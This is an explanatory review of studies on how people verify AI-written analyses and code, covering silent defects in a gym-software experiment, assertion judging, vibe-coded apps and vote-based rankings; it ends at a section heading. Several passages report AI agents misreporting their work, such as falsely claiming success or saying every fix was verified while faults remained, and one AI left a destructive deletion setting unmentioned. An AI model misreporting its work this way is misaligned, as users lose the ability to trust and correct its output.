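Code that runs to completion, or even passes its tests, can still contain silent defects. Among the 88 accounts of fixing a bug, 31 mentioned no check except running the code. That would show whether the error message had gone, but perhaps not whether the fix had changed the analysis. The figures are lower bounds, since people may not have written down everything they did. O'Brien and colleagues also counted phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant automated tests.

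Researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. It was higher among those who had more confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) or in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). The survey has no ground truth, so it can't show whether the confident people were wrong. But a colleague's assurance that they are sure about an AI analysis gives little information about how they checked it.

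Informal checks are common among specialists too. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports that 8 of 18 data visualisation practitioners looked for visible errors, which one called the "sniff test". Five spot-checked individual values, and only three compared the output with the raw data. People's backgrounds also influence how they check. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) studied 22 analysts. According to *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), those comfortable with code read it, while others preferred explanations in words or went back to the original data.

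### What a plausible chart or number can reveal

Some of Virk and Liu's participants wanted charts and concrete figures instead of statistical terms. A chief marketing officer complained that without them, "we're just supposed to trust the results". Charts make some errors obvious, such as a month with negative sales or a trend that contradicts what everyone in the company remembers. Looking at the chart may be enough to check a change of colour or line thickness. A researcher surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues called a chart "literally visually validated", and respondents who had used AI for charts were more confident in their evaluations than those who had used it for other tasks.

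A chart shows only the data used to draw it. Suppose an analysis combines a list of orders with a customer list in which every customer appears twice. All the sales figures double but the chart keeps the same shape, so only someone who knows the true total would spot the error on the axis. If the analysis instead drops every order with no region recorded, the remaining bars may look reasonable.

People who check whether a result is plausible compare it with what they already expect, so they tend to catch large or surprising errors. They rarely catch an error that matches their own mistake. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* mentions a study in which people gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that matched their initial errors.

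A correct number can also be almost useless to the reader. When the AI compared two models for predicting sales, it reported that the better one had a mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales) of about 133,936,095. The square root, about 11,573, is in the same units as sales and gives a rough idea of the typical error. An error of that size would be excellent if sales were usually in the millions, but it would make the predictions useless if sales were usually around 10,000. The AI showed which model was better but not whether either was good enough to use.

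Other numbers are meaningful only if the data meet some condition. For example, factories use a capability index to describe how well a process keeps within its limits, but the index is valid only if the process is stable. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 recent AI models industrial analyses in which such conditions sometimes failed. In 216 of 234 attempts at the tasks that called for a change of method, the models still calculated capability indices after a chart had shown that the process was unstable.

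The agents did not always use the invalid figures in their reports. Experts who reviewed reports from 11 of the models estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course (uncertainty range 31% to 61%). Peng and colleagues built these failures into the tasks, so 47% is not the share of everyday analyses that are wrong, but it does show that the problem persisted after Llama 3.1. An index from an unstable process looks like a valid one, and a manager who doesn't know that the process must be stable has no reason to ask whether it was.

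O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the most useful distinction between checks is whether they bring in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. A total from the accounts department or a calculation by hand does this, but rereading the output or asking the same AI to explain it does not. One researcher made two small files for which the right answer was easy to work out, then ran the AI's code on them. A manager could ask a chatbot to repeat its analysis on an invented table of five orders and add up the sales on paper. That would expose the doubled customers if the table included one, but it would not reveal that the analysis had ignored holidays.

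## Code with silent defects from a coding agent

The marketers in Virk and Liu's study never saw the code behind the analyses. Programmers can read an agent's code, run it on their own inputs and change it, so they should find more of its silent defects. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by wrongly reporting success. Session records like these can't show how many defects programmers miss, because a defect is counted only if the developer noticed it and said so.

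Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 chatbot conversations. In 79% of the conversations the model classed as failures, the user gave no clear sign of a problem, though some of these users may have noticed the failure and left. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the flaws in their experiment, so they could count the ones people actually overlooked.

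### Six functions and an incomplete check

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old. Six described themselves as beginners who could read and write simple Python scripts, 23 as intermediate programmers and seven as advanced. Each participant completed six tasks. In each task, an AI agent wrote one function, a small piece of a program that takes an input and returns a result. The functions were ones a gym's software might use, such as one that merged overlapping class times and another that calculated what members owed.

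Participants had a brief with the requirements and an example, an editor showing the code, a chat with the agent, and an area for running the code on their own inputs. The agent edited the file directly. Participants had to run a set of checks on each function and could submit it only if it passed. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and that a pass did not guarantee the code met every requirement or handled every unusual case.

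The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it had a silent defect but passed the checks. In the remaining two, it had an obvious defect and failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw the results for all three, and then did three more. After each task, they rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work and how confident they were that the final code met all the requirements.

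Participants readily identified the obvious defects, which was almost inevitable because they couldn't move on until the checks passed. These defects were also cruder than the silent ones. In the billing task, the obvious defect returned an empty result, while the silent one ignored refunds. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a failed check from the effect of the defect itself. A fairer comparison would give two groups the same refund error, with checks that catch it for only one group.

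### How many silent defects people repaired

Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They handed over the other 43 unrepaired, a false acceptance rate of 61%. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people tried to fix code that was already right, so F and d' are unknown.

| Task | Silent defect | Repaired | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average minutes |
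|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
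| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Work out members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

Repair rates for the six defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% can't be generalized to other silent defects. The hardest defect was a one-character error. The code compared the start of one class with the end of another using "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it merged a class ending at ten o'clock with one starting at ten in the same room.

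Participants with more Python skill repaired more of their silent defects. Beginners repaired 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners with two silent defects each, so they made about two repairs out of twelve, and one more would have raised their rate to 25%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success at repairing the defects.

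Professional developers also miss silent defects. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 99.1% said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. That figure doesn't show how often they do so. Developers who reported reading the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, but they could report only bugs that were later discovered.

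### From a first check to a repair

In the billing task, the agent had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but its code treated refunds as cancellations. A user could find this silent defect by comparing the code's total with the correct one for a member who pays $50 and gets $50 back. The total should be zero, but the code gives $50.

Neither rerunning the example in the brief nor asking the agent to check its work would necessarily expose this. A test with a cancelled charge would check a real requirement, but the code would pass it. A test with a charge and an equal refund would produce the wrong total, but the participant would still have to recognise that it was wrong, correct the code and run it again.

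Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages to the agent, test inputs and edits to trace how far participants got with each of the 71 silent defects. Where these records were unclear, they also used video.

| How the attempt ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement that the defect didn't affect | 5 |
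| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |
| Repaired it after checking a relevant requirement | 26 |
| Repaired it in another way | 2 |

The first five rows add up to the 43 failures, and the last two add up to the 28 repairs. Dissanayake and colleagues give two accounts of the last row. In one, both participants found the defect by reading the code, and in the other, one of them found it through a general check.

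Participants usually repaired the defect once they had chosen a specific requirement to examine. Of the 40 attempts that got this far, 35 produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised it in 30 of those 35 and repaired it in 26 of those 30, so about seven in eight attempts succeeded at each step. In 29 of the 43 failed attempts, the participant never examined a specific requirement.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the checks, so ignoring the warning about them was not why people failed. But much of this extra work could not have exposed the defect. One participant ran the checks and some test cases, and assumed the code was correct when both passed. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. But a third noticed that the brief's example had no tags that differed only in capitalization, tried some, and saw the code fail.

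The counts are somewhat uncertain because silently reading the right line leaves little evidence. Two researchers independently coded about a quarter of the data and agreed on 75% of it.

### Confidence, time and thoroughness

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 unrepaired defects. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for repaired defects and 4.12 for unrepaired ones. In the second, it was 4.22 and 3.94. Confidence also varied little between tasks, averaging 4.08 even on the overlapping-classes task, where one person in twelve succeeded.

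The timing of the question explains part of this. Participants rated their confidence in the final code, after some had repaired the defect. Those who had repaired it and those who had never suspected it all had code that passed the checks and knew of no remaining problem. Both groups therefore had reason to be confident, although only the participants who had made the repair were right. Dissanayake and colleagues might have seen a larger difference if they had asked before anyone made a repair.

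Time was a better signal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the ones they missed. But some of the extra time may have gone to repairing defects after finding them. The time a careful check needs also depends on the task. Participants spent longer on the overlapping classes task than on the bills task, yet only one found the defect in the classes task, while nine found the one in the bills task. Requiring ten minutes of checking for every function would not necessarily improve the checking.

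When participants resolved the defect, they spent 62.2% of their time not typing, compared with 42.5% when they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking, though keystroke records can't confirm this. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict whether someone would find the defect.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat related to whether they caught a silent defect. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Among the sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other, ratings were 0.93 points higher on average for the one they caught. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing a person's own tasks, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

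Thoroughness may work better than confidence because people can remember whether they ran a test but can't directly observe whether the code is free of defects. Finding a flaw may also make people feel they were thorough, which would inflate the difference.

### After feedback or a visible failure

Participants repaired 27.8% of silent defects in the first round (10 of 36) and 51.4% in the second (18 of 35), after seeing their results. They went beyond the required checks about equally often in both rounds, in about 92% of cases in the first and 91% in the second. Through these extra checks, they produced evidence of the defect 15 times in the first round and recognised it 11 times, compared with 20 and 19 times in the second. After adjustment for the task, the improvements in recognition and repair were statistically significant, but the increase in evidence was not.

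Feedback is a likely cause of the improvement. One participant who had expected to pass all three tasks failed one and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". But everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. Confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, averaging 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. They treat this as suggestive evidence that a failure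 prompts closer checking only briefly.

The evidence is thin because the 24 defects came from twelve people and the 11 from only six. One repair also appears to be missing from the counts. Participants reportedly repaired 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14, but the repairs listed for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing repair belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

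A brief increase in care after a visible failure doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Participants repaired 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If people became more careful after a failure and then relaxed, their repair rate should have returned to roughly that level, not fallen to 9%. The correct task may have reassured them too much, but with six people the low rate could easily be due to chance.

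### Defects that current agents leave behind

The planted defects were small and artificial, but current agents also leave silent defects in realistic work. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 212 changes to open-source software that each introduced a defect somebody later fixed. The median time from change to fix was 88 days, so these developers waited far longer for feedback than the participants in the experiment. In 129 cases, the defect produced a wrong result without an error.

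Patel and colleagues gave the original tasks to agents based on eleven AI models. On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed only 14.8% while also avoiding the later defect. So about three-quarters of the solutions that did what the task asked still contained a known kind of defect. The best agent completed 24.5% of the tasks while avoiding the defect. The defect rate in everyday work is probably lower, since the researchers chose tasks on which human developers had already made mistakes.

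The models' average success rate rose to 91.2% when the researchers told them about the defect. The agents could usually handle the problem but had overlooked it, much like the participants who never tested a refund. Instructions to look ahead for problems raised the best agent's score by 11 points but often reduced success on the original task. Popular ready-made instructions for code review did not help agents avoid the later defects.

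This matters because some participants in the gym experiment had asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents extend the same piece of software in stages, without telling them whether the earlier stages worked. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Nobody had asked the agents to look for errors, so the figure doesn't show how well they would do if asked. It does show that an agent can keep building on faulty code without alerting its user.

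### Judging statements of what code should do

One way to make checking easier is to have people review assertions, which are shorter than the full program. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true, such as "the result is in alphabetical order", and raises an error if it isn't. If people can tell whether an assertion is right, a computer can use it to test the program. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell right assertions from wrong ones.

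The 86 participants, about two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions that older OpenAI models had written. Each assertion came with a short Python function and a description of what the function should do. Participants could assume the function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion described it accurately. The researchers prepared one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions.

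Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion or their verdict on it was right. With H at 0.49 and F at 0.261, d' is about 0.62 and c about 0.33, so they had limited ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned somewhat towards accepting them. At these rates, accepting every assertion would be more accurate than the participants' verdicts whenever fewer than about 35% of the assertions were wrong.

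The gap was widest for a function that returned the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. About 92% of participants accepted the correct assertion, but only 10% rejected the incorrect one, which required the result to keep any repeats from the first list. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the incorrect assertion requires two. The first list had no repeats in either of the description's two worked examples, so a participant who tested the assertion on them would have found nothing wrong, just as rerunning the example in the billing brief might not have exposed the missing refunds.

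Not every function showed this pattern. For a bracket-matching function, 82% of participants rejected the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. The researchers had not originally set out to study the difference between correct and incorrect assertions, but it was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Participants took an average of 123.0 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97.1 seconds when they missed it. They did not have to repair anything, so repair time can't explain the difference, though it might in the gym experiment. But they may have spent some of the extra time confirming a suspicion. Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging 50 assertions. They often looked for a counterexample, but usually only after something had struck them as wrong. Of the 12 judgements that relied at least partly on intuition, seven were wrong.

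Plain-English explanations did not make people more accurate, even when they matched the assertion exactly, although Kaufman and colleagues had expected them to help. People were less accurate with explanations that left out part of the assertion than with exact ones. These incomplete explanations also made people more confident than no explanation did (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99).

Programming experience did not predict accuracy in the assertion experiment, although skill in Python did predict success in the gym experiment. These results need not conflict, because judging a single line takes less programming skill than finding and repairing a defect in a function, and the gym result was based on small groups. The assertion experiment used short functions and text from old models, so it is weak evidence of how often current models write incorrect assertions. People's difficulty in judging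 assertions is less likely to have changed.

### Testing a program without reading it

All these participants could read at least simple code. People who build apps without reading code can't inspect the faulty line, so they have to rely on explanations, which gave the programmers no measurable help. They may also be more likely to defer to the tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI than in their own ability to do the task, while experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves.

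But choosing a specific requirement to examine, the step where most people failed in the gym experiment, depends largely on knowing what the program is for. A gym owner can enter a $50 charge and a $50 refund and check whether the total is zero. The owner might even think of back-to-back classes sooner than a programmer would, because the owner schedules them every week. The owner couldn't repair the code but could tell the agent that the program ignores refunds. The 91.2% success rate in Patel and colleagues' study suggests that agents can usually fix a defect once someone has described it.

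Software can also suggest cases to consider. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers to find the correct function in sets of five, where the other four were faulty and written by AI. Without help, they succeeded 40% of the time. They succeeded 84% of the time when they first answered two questions about whether a given input should produce a given result, and the software removed any function inconsistent with their answers.

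Answering such a question takes no knowledge of code. One function had to recognise two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and some participants had to say whether "Hello_world" should count. All of them correctly said no. But the experiment doesn't show that people who can't read code would do as well, because participants had to choose among the remaining functions themselves. The researchers had also made sure that each question would eliminate at least one faulty function.

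When participants had to supply the result themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without help. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the proposed answer of 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out said 3. That mistake would make the software discard the correct function. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip questions they are unsure about. Even a good set of questions covers only results that the person can see and work out in advance, so it could reveal that a bill is wrong but not that strangers can read a password file.

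## Apps built by people who cannot program

Someone who can't program can now describe an app to an AI in ordinary words, try the result and ask for changes until it seems right. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this practice vibe coding in February 2025. In his version, the user can "forget that the code even exists" (quoted in Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, 2026). Others use the term for any programming with AI help, even when a programmer reads and edits the code. The chief executive of Replit, which sells vibe-coding tools, has claimed that 75% of its users never write a line of code.

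An app's owner can test what is on the screen but can't see what the app has stored, who else can read that data, or what the app will do in a situation that hasn't come up yet. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose owner asks for discount codes. The AI adds a box and an "Apply" button, and a valid code brings up the message "Discount applied!" The program calculates the lower total but neither displays nor saves it. An owner who reads only the message would think the feature works, even though the total on the screen hasn't changed. If the program had displayed the new total without saving it, the owner would have had to reload the page to discover the error.

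### Twenty-three failures in four apps

Vir and colleagues studied how such apps go wrong by having Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial vibe-coding service, build the same four apps. These were a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each app went through four stages with the same scripted prompts: a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation and a changed feature. Before any code existed, the researchers wrote down what each app should do, and they checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and at least one from every system.

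The researchers looked for the failures themselves, so their count indicates how many there were but doesn't measure how many a lay user would notice. Some failures would be hard to miss, but others appear only if the user takes a specific action.

| App | Failure | What a user must do to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Image gallery | Clicking a small picture opens a different one | Click a picture |
| Task board | Dropping a card on the archive area does nothing | Drag a card there |
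| Shop | A discount code fails if the basket holds a limited-edition item | Use the code with such an item |
| Task board | A task can jump from "not started" to "finished", against an earlier rule | Try a move that the rule forbids |
| Speaker scheduler | The speakers and the schedule disappear | Reload the page |
| Image gallery | Favourites point to different pictures | Reload the page and remember the favourites |

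All three systems produced the last failure. Suppose the gallery shows a lighthouse, a cat and a bridge, and the user marks the cat as a favourite. The app should save an identifier for the cat picture, but it saves the picture's position, 2. While the page stays open, the cat remains second, so the heart marking the favourite appears in the right place and the feature passes any test the user makes. The next day the gallery loads with the bridge second, and the app puts the heart on the bridge. A user with one favourite would probably notice, but a user with forty might only feel that the collection looks odd.

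In other failures, a new prompt broke something that had worked before. The scheduler had a rule that a speaker could occupy only one slot. When a later prompt allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three systems dropped the rule. A user who tests only the newest change will miss this kind of failure. To catch it, the user would have to repeat all the old tests after every change, and the number of tests increases as the app grows.

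### Checking an app by pointing at it

FlowCheck, the tool that Vir and colleagues built, lets users state what should happen without reading code. The user opens the app inside the tool and fills in a sentence of the form "when I take this action, these things update" by clicking on the button and on the total. The user can also pick from a list of the app's stored data and the outside services it calls. The tool turns the sentence into a formula, such as

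P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

where A is the user's action, w means that the app writes something and r means that it reads something. The formula requires the app to write a new total, based on the code in the box, every time the user clicks "Apply". A 0 in place of the 1 would mean that this must never happen. FlowCheck then searches the program, without running it, for any route from the click that breaks the requirement. In the shop example every route does, because the program never writes the total to the screen.

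This search covers situations that the user hasn't tried. In one of the test apps, a booking page updated the total cost only for four guests or fewer. An owner who tried it with two guests would see nothing wrong, but FlowCheck also examines what happens with five or more.

The user still has to think of the right requirement. If the gallery's owner requires only that favourites survive a reload, FlowCheck checks that the app saves something and later reads it back. The faulty gallery does both, so it would apparently pass. To catch the bug, the owner would also have to require that the saved value identifies the picture rather than its position, and someone who has never seen the bug has little reason to think of that. FlowCheck also mainly checks where a value comes from, not the arithmetic, so a discount code that takes off 2% instead of 20% could pass.

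Vir and colleagues tested the accuracy of FlowCheck's checks on four more apps, modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They set 14 to 21 requirements for each app and had an AI agent introduce 30 violations in total. FlowCheck flagged all 30 and raised no false alarms. The researchers also asked three AI models to find bugs in the same code. Claude did best, finding 26 of the 30 when given a list of the requested features and unusual cases to consider. With such detailed instructions, the models often located a planted flaw but then classified it as intended behaviour.

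The comparison gives FlowCheck an advantage, because every planted flaw broke a requirement that the researchers had already written in its language. The tool could fully express and check only 11 of the 23 failures in the first study. It also can't fully check apps built with popular frameworks such as React, which create the screen while the program runs. Vir and colleagues have not yet run their planned study with vibe coders, so nobody knows whether lay users would state the requirements that matter.

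### Knowing the risks and checking for them

People who can't program seem to know that AI code may be faulty. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders online: 54 non-developers with no formal programming training, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. The table shows the median answer to some of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

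| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If an error occurs, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
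| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last two rows show statistically significant differences between the groups. Professionals also reported checking AI code more often. About 45% of them said they always check it before using it, and the only people who said they never check it were non-developers.

Fawzy and colleagues suggest that most people are aware of the risks but only experienced people can act on them. They offer this as a hypothesis, because the survey recorded what people said they did and did not test whether anyone could find a fault. The statements about quality were also very general, so a person could agree that AI code is fragile without ever considering whether strangers can read the customers' addresses.

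The reported differences are also fairly narrow. Non-developers did not differ significantly from professionals in how carefully they said they tested. The groups differed more in what they did after an error appeared. Prompting again may be sensible for someone who can't read code, but it works less well when the user can't say what is wrong.

After Fawzy and colleagues adjusted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they programmed without it, the groups no longer differed significantly in prompting again, giving up or checking. People who did more programming of their own reported checking more often and prompting again less. Experience may still be important, since time spent programming is much of what separates a professional from a non-developer.

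Knowledge of programming also seems to help people who never see the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues gave 100 university students three tasks on a platform that hid the code. The students had to reproduce one sample app, add features to another, and reproduce a third whose labels were chosen to give no clue to its purpose. They could explore each sample first, and the platform alerted them to features they hadn't tried. A grader then scored how well each required feature worked.

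The average score was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Students had tried every feature of the sample app in all but 3 of the 300 submissions, so they probably didn't score low because they didn't know what the app should do. But, as in the picture-copying experiment by Jahani and colleagues, the scores don't show whether students overlooked a fault or saw it and couldn't get it fixed.

Scores on a computer science test correlated with success at vibe coding (r = 0.39), as did marks for a short essay (r = 0.29). Adjusting for general reasoning ability lowered the correlation for computer science to 0.28 and the one for writing to 0.19, which was no longer statistically significant. Together, the test and the essay accounted for about 21% of the variation in vibe coding success. The quality of students' prompts correlated more strongly with success (r = 0.48). Students who were more frequent users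 of language models did somewhat worse, so familiarity with chatbots doesn't explain the advantage of those who knew more computer science.

All the students had completed an introductory computer science course, so the study compares students who knew more about programming with students who knew less, rather than programmers with lay users. It suggests programming knowledge helps with more than reading code, perhaps because it lets people break a request into parts or name what they want. The correlations can't show which of these, if either, is the cause.

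### A teacher's app for school trips

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) reports a more encouraging case. Cristina Mancas, who teaches at a primary school in Bucharest and has no background in software development, wrote most of a long description in Romanian of an app for managing school trips. Christian Mancas, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements. Google's AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes, and the two then spent more than 24 hours testing it.

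She tested how the app behaved, and he tested the design of the database, its queries and its backups. Anyone who knew how a school works and tried enough cases could have seen many of the faults they found. The app's calendar refused birth dates before 2013, as the description required, but a user who typed the date could enter any year, including one in the future. They moved one class trip to the year 1. In one summary of trips, the headings were off by one column, so the figures appeared under the wrong names.

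Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, corrected the app over four rounds of testing. They listed the faults, received a new version and tested it again. Each time, the AI replied that it had implemented and verified everything they had asked for. But the next version still accepted impossible birth dates, and only the one after that rejected them. The four rounds took more than 56 hours, including over 20 for the last full retest, which found no new bugs. They describe the result as nearly perfect and bug-free. The teacher did about 80% of the work.

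The computer scientist found a serious silent defect when he examined an exported copy of the database. The AI had set the links between tables to cascade deletions, so deleting one county would also delete its towns, their schools, the classes, the trips and the pupils' enrolments, which could mean hundreds of rows in seven other tables. Nobody had requested this, and the AI didn't mention it when it delivered the first two versions. It later named the setting, but only in a technical description of the exported file. A teacher working alone could have discovered the defect by deleting a county and then looking for its schools, but she would have needed a reason to try. The AI said it had since removed the setting from the exported file, but that doesn't by itself show what happens when someone deletes a county in the app.

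Mancas and Mancas also judged their own app. With a deadline approaching, they accepted a menu name they considered misleading. Their written procedure allows testing to end when the user decides to treat the remaining bugs as features. This can be reasonable for people who know what they need, but it means that "bug-free" describes how satisfied they are as well as how the software works.

One success shows that a non-programmer can do most of the testing of a fairly complex app, but not how often this happens. The circumstances were also unusually good. The teacher was an experienced user of database software, had just completed a course on Google's AI tools and had an expert beside her, who also built a comparison version in about four hours. The survey by Fawzy and colleagues covers far more people and is better evidence of what vibe coders usually do, or say they do, but it did not examine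 anyone's app. The two results are compatible, since people who often give up on debugging might do better with 56 hours and an expert's help. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues measured how many silent defects people miss when they can read code, but neither source here measures this for people who can't program.

### Voting after running the programs

Larger numbers of people have judged AI programs by voting. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, built a public site where a user asks for a program and two unnamed AI models each write one. The site runs both programs and shows the results at the same time, so that a faster model gains no advantage. The user can click through the programs, change the code and ask for revisions, then vote for one program, a tie or "both bad". In five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations. The researchers based their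 model rankings on 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run.

Running the programs makes some differences obvious. In one example, a user asked for a website to display photographs, and both models wrote code that looked reasonable. It became clear only when the code ran that one model had produced an attractive, working grid and the other had not. Someone who can't read code could make that comparison too, but many of the voters probably could read it, since Zhuo and colleagues advertised the voting site to open-source software communities and recruited 15 volunteer experts.

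Zhuo and colleagues measured the benefit for AI judges by asking 15 models to predict the users' votes, first from the code alone and then with screenshots or other results of running it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and most other models also improved, though one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where much of the quality is visible on the screen. Some gain was to be expected, because the users had seen the programs run and the added results gave the models similar information. The study doesn't show how often the users' votes were right.

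Voters can choose "both bad" when neither program is good enough to use, but the ranking counts this as a tie, so two broken programs affect the ranking in the same way as two equally good ones. People also vote soon after first trying the programs, so they can miss problems that more use would reveal. A voter who never reloads the gallery won't discover that it saves favourites by position, and one who books for two guests won't see what happens with five.

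### When votes are nearly tied

Even as a measure of preference, votes are often inconclusive. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many are needed to detect that people prefer one model to another. Let p be the share of votes for one of the two models, leaving out ties, and let δ be the distance of p from one half. For a 90% chance of detecting a real preference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of votes needed is about

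n = 2.63 / δ²

If 60% of voters prefer one model, δ is 0.10 and the comparison needs about 263 votes. If 55% do, it needs about 1,050, because halving δ quadruples the number of votes needed.

Lee treated a comparison as a near-tie if δ was 0.10 or less, and counted near-ties in votes from BigCodeArena, Chatbot Arena (where people compare written answers) and Pick-a-Pic (where they compare AI-generated pictures).

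| Collection | Comparisons | Minimum votes for each | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeArena | 66 pairs of models | 10 | 27 (41%) |
| Chatbot Arena | 34 pairs of models | 200 | 6 (17.6%) |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 pairs of models, each on one prompt | 10 | 710 (14.2%) |

Half of the near-ties in BigCodeArena had a margin of 0.049 or less. By Lee's formula, detecting a margin of 0.049 takes about 1,100 votes, but BigCodeArena has only 4,731 votes across all its pairs.

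Lee suggests that code remains hard to evaluate even when people can run it, because they also care about qualities such as readability, speed and design. The high share of near-ties fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. The minimum number of votes differs greatly between the collections, and results based on few votes are noisy. With only ten votes, a model that 70% of people prefer would still appear nearly tied about a third of the time, and two equally popular models would appear clearly different about as often. Each picture comparison also covers a single prompt, while comparisons in the other two collections combine many. The figure of 66 pairs is also puzzling, since the ten models that Zhuo and colleagues describe make only 45 pairs.

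A real near-tie can have several causes. The two programs may be equally good, which is plausible here because Zhuo and colleagues chose leading models of early 2025. Voters may want different things, so their preferences cancel out. Or one program may have a serious defect that few voters noticed. The vote count is the same in each case. Lee's analysis also leaves out the "both bad" votes, which people cast when they found neither program acceptable.

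Even a large margin of votes wouldn't show that the preferred app works correctly. If two picture galleries both save favourites by position, every user could vote for the better-looking one, and it could still mark the wrong pictures the next day if their order has changed.

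## Plans for everyday errands that an agent carries out

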